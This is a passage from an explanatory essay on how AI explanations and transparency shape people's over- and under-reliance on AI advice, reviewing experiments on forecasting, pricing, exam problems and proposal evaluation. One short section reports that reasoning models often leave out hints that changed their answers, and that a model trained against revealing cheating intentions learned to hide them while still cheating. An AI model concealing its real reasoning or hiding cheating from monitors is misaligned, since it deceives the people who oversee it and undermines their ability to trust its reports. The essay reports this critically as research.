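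He and colleagues mention a study that used people's familiarity with a task instead. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019), Schaffer and colleagues had people play a game about sharing a restaurant bill. Players who considered themselves very familiar with this kind of task reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less. Schaffer and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation which persuades a trusting user may have no effect on an overconfident one.

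The explanations in the logic experiment highlighted the parts of the text that had most influenced the AI. They didn't significantly change how much anyone relied on it, and only 28 per cent of the people who saw them considered them helpful or very helpful. Unlike a moving average, highlighted text doesn't let readers redo the calculation, so it gave them little to troubleshoot. It also gave them little help in noticing when their own reasoning was wrong.

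### A lesson in one's own mistakes

Half of the participants received a tutorial between the first six questions and another six. In it, they answered four questions with the AI's advice, then saw the correct answers. If they had chosen wrongly, they also read why their choice was wrong and the other one right. The rest answered the same four questions without feedback.

Among people who took the tutorial after misjudging their performance, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The 50 who had overestimated themselves also corrected more of their wrong answers when the AI was right (36 per cent, up from 24) and kept more of their right answers when it was wrong (52 per cent, up from 29). These gains did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance, which they had made stricter because they were testing four hypotheses.

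Among the 37 people who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73 to 55 per cent, and they accepted correct advice less often and wrong advice more often. He and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt superior to the AI because they learned how well they had really done. The tutorial may have encouraged this, because the AI was right on only two of the tutorial's four questions, which would have made it seem less accurate than it was.

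But regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for both changes. People who score higher than they expected have often been lucky, and people who score lower have often been unlucky. On the next six questions, their luck will tend to even out with or without a tutorial. This fits the results well. After the tutorial, the two groups scored 55 and 51 per cent, close to the average of 57 per cent for all participants over the whole experiment.

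He and colleagues tested the before-and-after changes only among people who had taken the tutorial, so this test can't show whether the tutorial caused the underestimators' decline. Underestimators who received no feedback might have declined just as much. When the researchers compared the second set of answers from all participants who took the tutorial with those from all who didn't, they found no significant difference. They suggest that benefits for one group and harm to the other may have cancelled out, but a tutorial with little effect on anyone would give the same result.

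### When the user knows something the system doesn't

Like the birdwatcher, an allocator gains from overriding the system only where she is more accurate than it is. The clearest reason she might be more accurate is that she has relevant information the system lacks.

Sometimes users can tell that a system's output is wrong by common sense, without understanding the algorithm. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions pricing software that tracked competitors' prices and eventually priced a textbook at $23 million. Another pricing failure set thousands of products at £0.01, costing some small sellers as much as £100,000.

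Other information is local. A district manager at Weave described a shopping mall whose owner was running for mayor and held events there that attracted more visitors. Some stores also had regular customers who bought discounted goods in bulk to resell elsewhere. These customers needed little help, so the stores could sell a lot with few staff. *An intelligent fashion replenishment system based on data analytics and experts judgement* (2019) describes a system built to use such knowledge. The system proposes an order for each store, then brings in the store manager's judgement.

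Having information is not enough, however, because the forecast may already include it. Suppose a store normally sells 100 units of a product a week, and a promotion will add 30. If there has been no promotion lately, an average of recent sales gives 100, and an allocator is right to add 30. But if the model takes promotions into account, it already predicts 130, and adding 30 makes the forecast 30 units too high.

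Transparency is useful here because an allocator who knows that the moving average uses only past sales can tell that it omits next week's promotion. With the opaque model, she has to find out what data it uses or risk counting the promotion twice. She could check this from a list of the inputs, without seeing the whole calculation. Such a list might help people use what they know without leading them to rework the arithmetic, though none of these experiments tested it.

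She must also get the size of the correction roughly right. If the forecast is too low by *d* units and she adds *a*, the remaining error is the distance between *d* and *a*, which is smaller than the original error as long as *a* is between 0 and 2*d*. If the promotion adds 30 units that the forecast missed, a correction of 50 still helps because it reduces the error to 20. A correction of 70 increases the error to 40, even though she was right about the promotion.

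A company could test whether its allocators' corrections help by applying a random half of them and sending the recommended quantity in the other cases. Comparing sales, stockouts and leftover stock between the two groups would show whether the allocators know something useful. It would also give the allocators feedback that ordinary sales records don't provide.

Even that would not settle disagreements about goals. Weave's finance team gave store managers a spreadsheet that calculated the maximum number of staff hours from forecast sales and a payroll target. One manager scheduled 2,116 hours in a week for which the maximum was 1,814, about 17 per cent more. The rule was also so easy to understand that people could work backwards from the answer they wanted. Another manager admitted to entering a random number and adjusting it until the spreadsheet showed the target.

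Several managers said that the spreadsheet consistently underestimated how many staff they needed, and many had permission from their district managers to exceed its limit. They also wanted to give their most experienced staff a full 40 hours a week, because cutting those hours would have hurt morale. The developers also doubted the payroll target, since sales depend partly on how many people are working. Anyone who counted every extra hour as under-reliance would be assuming that the finance team had chosen the right goal.

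## When stated reasons make wrong recommendations more acceptable

In most of the cases so far, a system's reasons gave people grounds to reject its advice, but reasons can also lead people to accept wrong advice. Suppose the birdwatcher's app wrongly identifies a bird as a chiffchaff and gives dark legs as the reason. Dark legs are what she would have looked for, so she writes down the wrong bird. If the app had given only the name, she might have looked again.

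### An excuse for the mistakes

Even an explanation of a machine's errors can raise trust in the machine. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain at an American army base and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also judged each slide. The students trusted the aid at first but distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was reliable.

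Some students also learned that the aid might err because it looked for human shapes, and things such as the shading of a tree can have a human shape too. These students trusted and relied on the aid more, even when their trust wasn't warranted.

The explanation stopped people from giving up on a good aid over a few mistakes, but it also made them more forgiving of a poor one. People can know why an aid makes mistakes without knowing how often it makes them. The same reason could explain the mistakes of an aid that is wrong on 5 per cent of slides and one that is wrong on 40 per cent.

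### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Showing people how a system works can also do harm without making them trust it more. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to predict apartment selling prices in four experiments.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. One group worked without help. The other four saw predictions from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see the formula. For the ordinary apartments, both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so these four groups differed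 only in how the model looked.

After ten practice apartments, participants priced twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price. The results for the first ten of the twelve, all ordinary apartments, were as follows.

| Average difference between | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden | No model |
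|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at the prediction and the prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Own price and the prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Own price and the actual price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. All four groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model, so understanding it better did not reduce under-reliance.

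The last two apartments were unusual. The twelfth was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1.05 million in total, which made its prediction far too high. People who could see the formula could have traced the mistake to the bathrooms, yet they corrected the price less than people who could not see it (p = 0.003). The same thing happened in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

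The eleventh apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In both experiments, people who saw the formula priced this apartment less accurately, but their prices were not significantly closer to the model's. So the clearest evidence that seeing the formula made people correct the model less comes from a single invented apartment.

The other two experiments suggest an explanation. In the third, people gave their own price before they saw the model, and the visible formula did no harm. In the fourth, the formula again did harm, but not to people who saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible formula gave people so much to look at that they failed to notice the odd combination of rooms.

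If so, the formula distracted people more than it persuaded them. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula did say they were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, but this difference did not appear in the second experiment.

Unlike the people pricing apartments, the fashion allocators overruled an understandable model more often than an opaque one. They knew their stores and could think of things the model had missed, such as a concert or a slow January. The people pricing apartments were amateurs paid a flat $2.50 regardless of accuracy. Estate agents would probably notice three bathrooms in a tiny apartment whether or not they saw the model's formula.

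### Written reasons for right and wrong answers

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write a fluent paragraph supporting almost any answer, including a wrong one, whereas a pricing formula can only display the features it contains. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations from a language model made participants rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers.

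In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. For each problem, they saw an answer from the model DeepSeek R1 and judged whether it was correct, earning 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

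Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw the full text the model generated before answering (its reasoning trace) or a summary of that text, which is closer to what the big AI companies show their users. Another group saw an argument for the answer, which a second model had written afterwards.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
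| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Later arguments raised acceptance of both, but much more for right answers. The study concludes that traces and later arguments both increase acceptance regardless of whether the answer is correct, but its figures for the traces don't support this.

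Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a change of less than roughly 14 points could easily be due to chance. Only the two largest rises in acceptance of right answers reach that size. People accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever explanation they saw. Even a fifth group, which read arguments for and against each answer, accepted 47 per cent of them.

A larger experiment found no such benefit for right answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a person earned more than a set income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

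People followed the model significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The persuasive explanation had a slightly weaker effect, and the extreme one was weaker still, perhaps because it sounded like a sales pitch. None of the explanations measurably changed accuracy.

With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction ends up with the right answer. If *q* is the share of the model's predictions that are right, then:

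Change in accuracy = *q* × (change in acceptance of right predictions) − (1 − *q*) × (change in acceptance of wrong predictions)

GPT-4o was right in about 70 per cent of these cases. If explanations had raised acceptance of both right and wrong predictions by 10 percentage points, accuracy would have risen by 7 − 3 = 4 points. For accuracy to stay the same, acceptance of wrong predictions would have to rise 2.33 times as much as acceptance of right ones.

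An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues gives some support for this. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. People who saw only the predictions were better at telling which ones to follow. But the experiment may have missed a small rise in accuracy, so acceptance of wrong predictions may have risen less than the calculation suggests.

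### When people can check the reasons

Explanations seem to help more when people can check them against something in front of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model explanations on two tasks. One was to work out which picture completes a pattern, and the other was to assess short written arguments in questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 60% of items in both tasks.

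In a preliminary study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. They got 37.0 per cent right alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after seeing an explanation as well. Only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy.

The main studies had 20 people in each group and measured how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right, and how often they found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

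| Task and support | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, AI's probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT, explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT, AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

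On the puzzles, people with explanations recovered from few of the AI's mistakes, but the differences between the groups were not significant. On the LSAT questions, people with the AI's explanations did best on both measures. Their overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the answer and 60 per cent for the AI alone.

The rise in LSAT accuracy is well supported. The evidence that explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes is weaker, because the paper reports identical test results for recovery and accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error.

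Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation in words suits a task in words. A reader can compare each step of an explanation with the argument on the page, but has to turn a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. However, the LSAT explanations were written by a newer AI model than the one used in the other study, so better explanations could account for some of the difference.

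How hard an explanation is to check probably matters too. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Vasconcelos describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task without it. People simply accepted the AI's answer. She expects people to engage more with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

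### Good objections to good proposals

Experienced evaluators can follow wrong recommendations too. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage proposals for a competition. Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, with or without a written rationale.

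The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not improve decisions compared with recommendations alone. They may also have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

It is unclear whether recommendations with rationales led to better decisions than no AI help, because accounts of the study differ. In the 2025 version, evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those who had no AI help. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a press report on later findings, quotes the researchers as saying that bare recommendations improved decisions while rationales did not. Adding a rationale to a recommendation did not improve anything in either account.

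An expert panel's judgment was the standard for a correct decision, since nobody could know which proposals would eventually succeed. According to Wright, the rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more good proposals by that standard.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the company Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 per cent of the time overall, with or without a rationale. Evaluators who never saw its recommendation agreed with it 54 per cent of the time. So the rationales may have affected which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed.

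Rejections may be especially easy to justify. Every early-stage proposal has weaknesses, so an AI can list accurate objections even to a very good one. An evaluator who confirms that each objection is true still hasn't checked whether the proposal's strengths outweigh its weaknesses. Comparing the AI's criteria with her own won't help either, because she would probably raise some of the same objections.

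The researchers think that people read the rationale instead of examining the proposal independently. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, also found that when the AI explained its advice, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to judge. However, they did not accept significantly more advice or feel more confident, so reading the explanation instead of checking the plan doesn't always increase acceptance.

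People can also adopt an AI's reasons as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experienced data analysts to assess a policy with the help of an AI agent. At several points the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin toss decided which one the agent would argue for. They chose the agent's method 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

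Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Both options were defensible, so this was not over-reliance in the strict sense. The study had no group whose agent recommended a method without arguing for it, so it can't show how much the arguments mattered. But the results raise a problem for anyone who hopes that people will judge an AI by comparing its criteria with their own, because people may have taken some of their criteria from the AI a few minutes earlier.

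### Reasons that did not produce the answer

People can learn about a system's competence by comparing criteria only if the system used the criteria it displays. The pricing formula did, and the dermatology AI diagnosed melanoma from the features it listed. But a language model's written reasons may have little to do with how it arrived at its answer.

One way to test this is to slip a hint into a question and see whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1, the model that answered the entrance-exam problems, did so 39 per cent of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that prompted it.

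Training can widen the gap. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention while still cheating. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated how much it had improved.

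Readers can't easily tell real reasons from invented ones. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw unfaithful and genuine explanations separately trusted responses with either kind equally. In the entrance-exam experiment, people said in 83.0 per cent of cases that arguments written afterwards by a second model helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said the same of the reasoning traces, which came from the model that gave the answer, in only 56.5 per cent of cases.

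People can have an illusion of understanding, in which they feel that they know how a system works when they don't. Ostinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that the mere prospect of an explanation can make people feel that they understand an algorithm.

The entrance-exam experiment also shows how closely this feeling is related to acceptance. We can use its published percentages to calculate how often people accepted right and wrong answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and when they did not.

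| Opinion of the reasoning trace | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Not helpful | 53% | 22% |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer and could hardly tell right ones from wrong ones. People who found it unhelpful were more sceptical and much better at telling them apart. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had already decided that an answer was right may have called the trace helpful for that reason. The table therefore doesn't prove that finding a trace helpful made people less critical.

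An explanation can still be useful if it isn't the real reason for the answer. A reader of an LSAT question can check whether an argument is valid without knowing where it came from, but she can't infer much from it about the next answer. If the museum's recommender really uses ships as a criterion, the visitor can expect more ships, but if a language model wrote "you like ships" only to justify a picture it had chosen in some other way, agreeing or disagreeing with that reason won't help her much to predict what it will recommend next.

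### When reasons lead to over-reliance or under-reliance

People who accept a recommendation only when its criteria match their own can reject correct recommendations and accept wrong ones. Suppose the birdwatcher in the earlier example uses her app this way. Its criteria matched hers in 60 per cent of its 700 correct answers and 30 per cent of its 300 wrong ones, so she would reject 280 correct answers and accept 90 wrong ones.

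Now suppose a language model writes the app's reasons and is good at producing ones that birdwatchers like. Its reasons match hers for 95 per cent of correct answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones. These numbers are also invented.

| | Reasons from a fixed method | Reasons from a fluent writer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers she rejects | 280 | 35 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 90 | 270 |
| Chance that the app is right after a match | 82% | 71% |

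Her rule hasn't changed, but her main error is now relying on the app too much rather than too little. A match is also very weak evidence that the app is right, since it raises the chance only from 70 to 71 per cent.

Whether this makes her worse off depends on how accurately she identifies the birds she judges herself. If she gets 65 per cent of them right, her joint accuracy with the app falls from 73.9 to 70.7 per cent. If she gets only half of them right, it rises from 66.5 to about 69.8 per cent, because she overrides fewer correct answers.

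The content of a reason can also make people less likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it is correct. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which explanations highlighted either gender or features relevant to the task. People who saw gender highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI, because they suspected bias. But their overrides were no more accurate than those of people who saw the task-relevant features.

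People are more likely to over-rely on a recommendation when they have no firm view before they see the reasons. The visible pricing formula did no harm to people who had first given their own price. In the entrance-exam experiment, depending on the kind of explanation, 21 to 33 per cent of the answers people accepted were wrong when they said they knew the solution, compared with 44 to 54 per cent when they said they could not solve the problem.

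People are also more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when the stated reasons sound equally good for right and wrong answers, when checking the reasons takes as much work as the task itself, or when the reasons draw attention away from the case. The risk may be higher when the recommendation is to reject something, because objections are easy to find, but the evidence for this comes from one study of innovation proposals.

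People are more likely to under-rely on a system when they already have their own answer or criteria and the system shows a fixed method that differs from them. The risk grows if the method looks too simple for the task, if people can follow the calculation closely enough to think they have found a mistake, or if it uses a feature they object to. The same expert may therefore reject good advice from a simple formula that ignores something she considers important and accept bad advice from a chatbot that mentions it.

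## How transparency can bring perceived and actual competence together

A display of criteria that reduces under-reliance can also increase over-reliance. Designers therefore need to know whether a display has helped people tell good advice from bad or has only made them more or less willing to take any advice, and the average acceptance rate doesn't show which.

### Why average acceptance is not enough

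Suppose the birdwatcher's app identifies 100 birds, each from one of two species, and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. When she rejects its answer, she writes down the other species. The invented numbers below show how she might respond to the name alone and to two different displays of reasons.

| | Name only | Useful reasons | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers she accepts, out of 70 | 63 (90%) | 60 (86%) | 42 (60%) |
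| Wrong answers she accepts, out of 30 | 24 (80%) | 9 (30%) | 21 (70%) |
| All answers she accepts | 87 | 69 | 63 |
| Birds she records correctly | 69 | 81 | 51 |

Both displays make her accept fewer answers. With the useful reasons, she accepts three fewer correct answers and 15 fewer wrong ones, so her calibration improves. With the misleading reasons, she becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. An experimenter who counted only acceptances would conclude that both displays discouraged her about equally.

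Accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI model judged each price from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, written explanations, or both.

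| What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Judged the price correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Between the first row and the last, acceptance of correct advice rose by 9.6 percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by 8.4. People mostly agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose by 5 points because three quarters of the advice was right, but anyone who accepted all of it would have scored 75 per cent. With an AI that was usually wrong, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy.

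### Measuring calibration

Researchers can ask people how competent they think a system is and correlate the answers with its actual competence. Cramer and colleagues did this in the art recommender experiment, using recall as the measure of actual competence. This works only if actual competence varies, either between systems or between users who each have their own profile.

A correlation between perceived and actual competence shows whether the two rise and fall together, but not whether people's beliefs are right on average. Suppose four apps are correct 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time, and the birdwatcher believes the figures are 70, 80, 90 and 100. The correlation is 1, yet she overestimates every app by 20 percentage points. Researchers should therefore also report the average difference between perceived and actual competence.

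Another method is to compare how often people accept correct and wrong recommendations. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, had 175 adults tell similar-looking animals apart and decide which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. When participants saw recommendations from an AI model, they rejected 9.5 per cent of the correct ones and 28.7 per cent of the wrong ones. This threefold difference seems to show good judgement.

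But people can reject wrong advice because they already know the answer. Participants answered some questions without help, so we can calculate how often their own answers matched recommendations they never saw. These figures are averages of the two tasks.

| | Agreed without seeing the recommendation | Agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 66% | 90.5% |
| Wrong recommendations | 35% | 71.3% |
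| Difference, in points | 31 | 19 |

Before participants saw the recommendations, their answers matched far more of the correct ones than the wrong ones. Seeing the recommendations narrowed that difference, because participants gave up many right answers to follow wrong advice.

The experiment also makes following the AI look worse than it would be in practice. Suresh and colleagues chose questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong, although the models were right 72 to 93 per cent of the time on these kinds of question. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 80 per cent of the time, they would answer about 78 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 65 per cent on their own.

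To separate people's response to advice from what they already knew, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed asking for an answer before the advice appears. They then calculate two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

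Both ratios exclude cases in which the advice matches the person's initial answer. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 and 0, while someone who never does scores 0 and 1. With only two possible answers, someone who switches at random in 30 per cent of disagreements scores 0.3 and 0.7. The ratios therefore add up to about 1 for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, and a higher sum suggests that the person can tell the difference.

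Schemmer and colleagues tested the method with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. For some participants, the display highlighted the words that had influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.296 | 0.389 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.719 | 0.695 |
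| Sum | 1.015 | 1.083 |

The researchers took the 0.719 to mean that people without explanations could recognise wrong advice fairly well. But these people also kept about 70 per cent of their wrong answers when the advice was right, so they seem to have been stubborn rather than discerning. The highlighted words led people to accept more correct advice (p = 0.05) but did not significantly change how often they resisted wrong advice. The sum rose by about 0.07, and a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests this may be due to chance.

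### When showing criteria can improve calibration

For people to judge a system's competence from its criteria, four things have to be true:

- The criteria on display are the ones the system used.
- The quality of the criteria is related to whether the recommendation is correct.
- The user can judge that quality.
- The standard she judges it by is sound.

If a language model's stated reason had nothing to do with its answer, the reader learns only how well it writes reasons.

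Real criteria don't help either if they look equally good for right and wrong answers. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its photograph and specification verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate that the AI was more likely to be right. People who could see that the verdicts agreed still accepted the advice more often, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

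Sometimes no display could help people tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people could learn, from random ones, which don't. If all the errors are random, a person does best to accept every recommendation if the system is better than she is on average, and none if it is worse.

People can use a pattern only if they recognise it. In the animal task, Suresh and colleagues offered a video showing the model's probability for each animal. For some wrong recommendations, both probabilities were very low and almost equal, which was a clear warning sign. People who had scored well on a maths and logic test tended to reject more of these recommendations if they had watched the video, while people who had scored badly tended to accept more. The difference was significant in only one of five groups, so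 this is weak evidence that the same display improved some people's judgement and harmed others'.

A user can also judge the criteria carefully but by a bad standard. Someone who sees a trend in random sales figures will rate a forecast lower for ignoring it, and understanding the method better may make her more confident in that judgment. Even in matters of taste, where her own preference is the standard, she may not be able to put that preference into words.

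Small weaknesses at each of these points can leave people with little useful information. Suppose the quality of the system's real criteria has a correlation of 0.75 with correctness. Suppose the correlation is also 0.75 between the quality of the real criteria and that of the displayed ones, between the quality of the displayed criteria and how they score on the user's standard, and between that score and her impression. If each step depends only on the one before, and the relationships are linear, her impression has a correlation of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, with correctness.

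Because the correlations multiply, a designer gains most by improving the step with the lowest correlation. Raising a correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the final correlation, while raising one from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only about a ninth. Clearer wording, for example, won't help much if the system's reasons look the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Saying when the method works

An explanation can include the facts that make a method suitable for a task. In the second forecasting experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, learning that forecasts were averages no longer made people use them less if they knew that demand had no trend. An explanation can also include when the method will fail, as in "This forecast is the average of the last ten weeks, so it will be too low if sales are growing." The shop manager then knows to check for sales growth.

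Srivastava and Feigh compared information about the situation with one-sentence explanations. Their 180 participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. The AI was right in 60 per cent of the trials and failed in certain weather conditions. People who saw neither the conditions nor an explanation decided correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for those who saw either or both.

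People who saw only the explanation switched to the AI's decision slightly more often than people who saw the conditions. People made better use of the system, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted it.

These benefits required time and mental effort from the participants. The approach also works only if the designers know when their system fails and the failures follow a pattern that users can see.

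### Showing past performance beside the criteria

People can use a system's past performance to decide how much to rely on it, even if they can't judge its criteria. Knowing its record could also correct the impression that a simple method must be a poor one. For instance, the manager may think better of an average if she can see that its forecasts have been more accurate than her own.

People don't always use accuracy figures. Suresh and colleagues told some participants how accurate the model was on the kind of question they were answering, and found no relation between the stated accuracy and how often people followed the model. People who watched a video about performance accepted more recommendations, both correct and wrong.

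Seeing a good system's record can even put people off it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) describes the researchers' earlier experiments, in which most people who knew nothing about an algorithm's performance chose its forecasts over their own. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, people were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the human make bigger mistakes. The researchers call this algorithm aversion.

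It might help to show users their own record next to the system's, especially for cases where they disagreed. This suggestion is untested, and the tutorial by He and colleagues did not clearly improve people's reliance.

Building a record also takes a lot of work, because someone has to find out the correct answers. A separate figure for each kind of case would be more useful than an overall average, but it would be based on fewer cases. If the app has been right about 16 of 20 willow warblers, its accuracy on that species could plausibly be between 58 and 92 per cent.

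### Giving reasons against as well as for

A shopper who reads a list of reasons in favour of a product learns why she might like it. If she also read a reason against it, she could learn about a feature that matters to her but isn't on the list.

Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, built a recommender that gives reasons both for and against a product. It uses a database of how things are connected to find reasons for each of several products. A reason for one product counts as a reason against another product that it doesn't apply to. For example, if the green phone's long battery life is a reason to buy it, the red phone's lack of that advantage is a reason not to buy the red phone.

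The researchers showed 31 students a phone recommendation with one reason for it, then a recommendation with one reason for it and one against. Most students agreed that the second version increased their confidence in the recommendations and in making the best choice. But all the students saw the versions in the same order, and every question asked whether the second was better, which may have encouraged them to agree. The researchers also did not check whether anyone chose a more suitable phone.

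The reasons came from the database rather than from the process that had chosen the phones, so a shopper could use them to compare products without learning much about the recommender. Hearing both sides also does little for someone who can't tell which argument is better, as in the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues.

People may welcome an adviser that argues for the other side, at least if it appeals to things they care about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and gave them advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. For example, one adviser might recommend that someone who puts family first turn down a promotion to spend time with their children, while another might recommend taking it because the money would support the children.

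People most often chose to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. This adviser received 40 per cent of the choices, about 8 percentage points more than the one that shared their values and recommended the option those values seemed to favour. But the researchers inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire, so some people may already have preferred the other one.

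This preference weakened when people considered using the advisers for new tasks. They rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult and in 38 per cent of choices about letting an adviser act for them. People may be willing to consult an adviser that gives good reasons for a different view but still not let it act for them.

### Making claims easy to check

People can check a specific claim. If an explanation mentions long wingtips, the birdwatcher can look for them, but she has no way to check "the overall appearance suggests a willow warbler." In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, explanations helped people with questions about written arguments, where they could compare the explanation with the text.

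*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between using an AI's explanation and using the evidence behind it. People who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used the explanations more tended to report relying on it more. The relationships were weak, and people who were already sceptical may have been more inclined to look at the evidence. Still, these results are a reason to give people easy access to the evidence, not only a summary.

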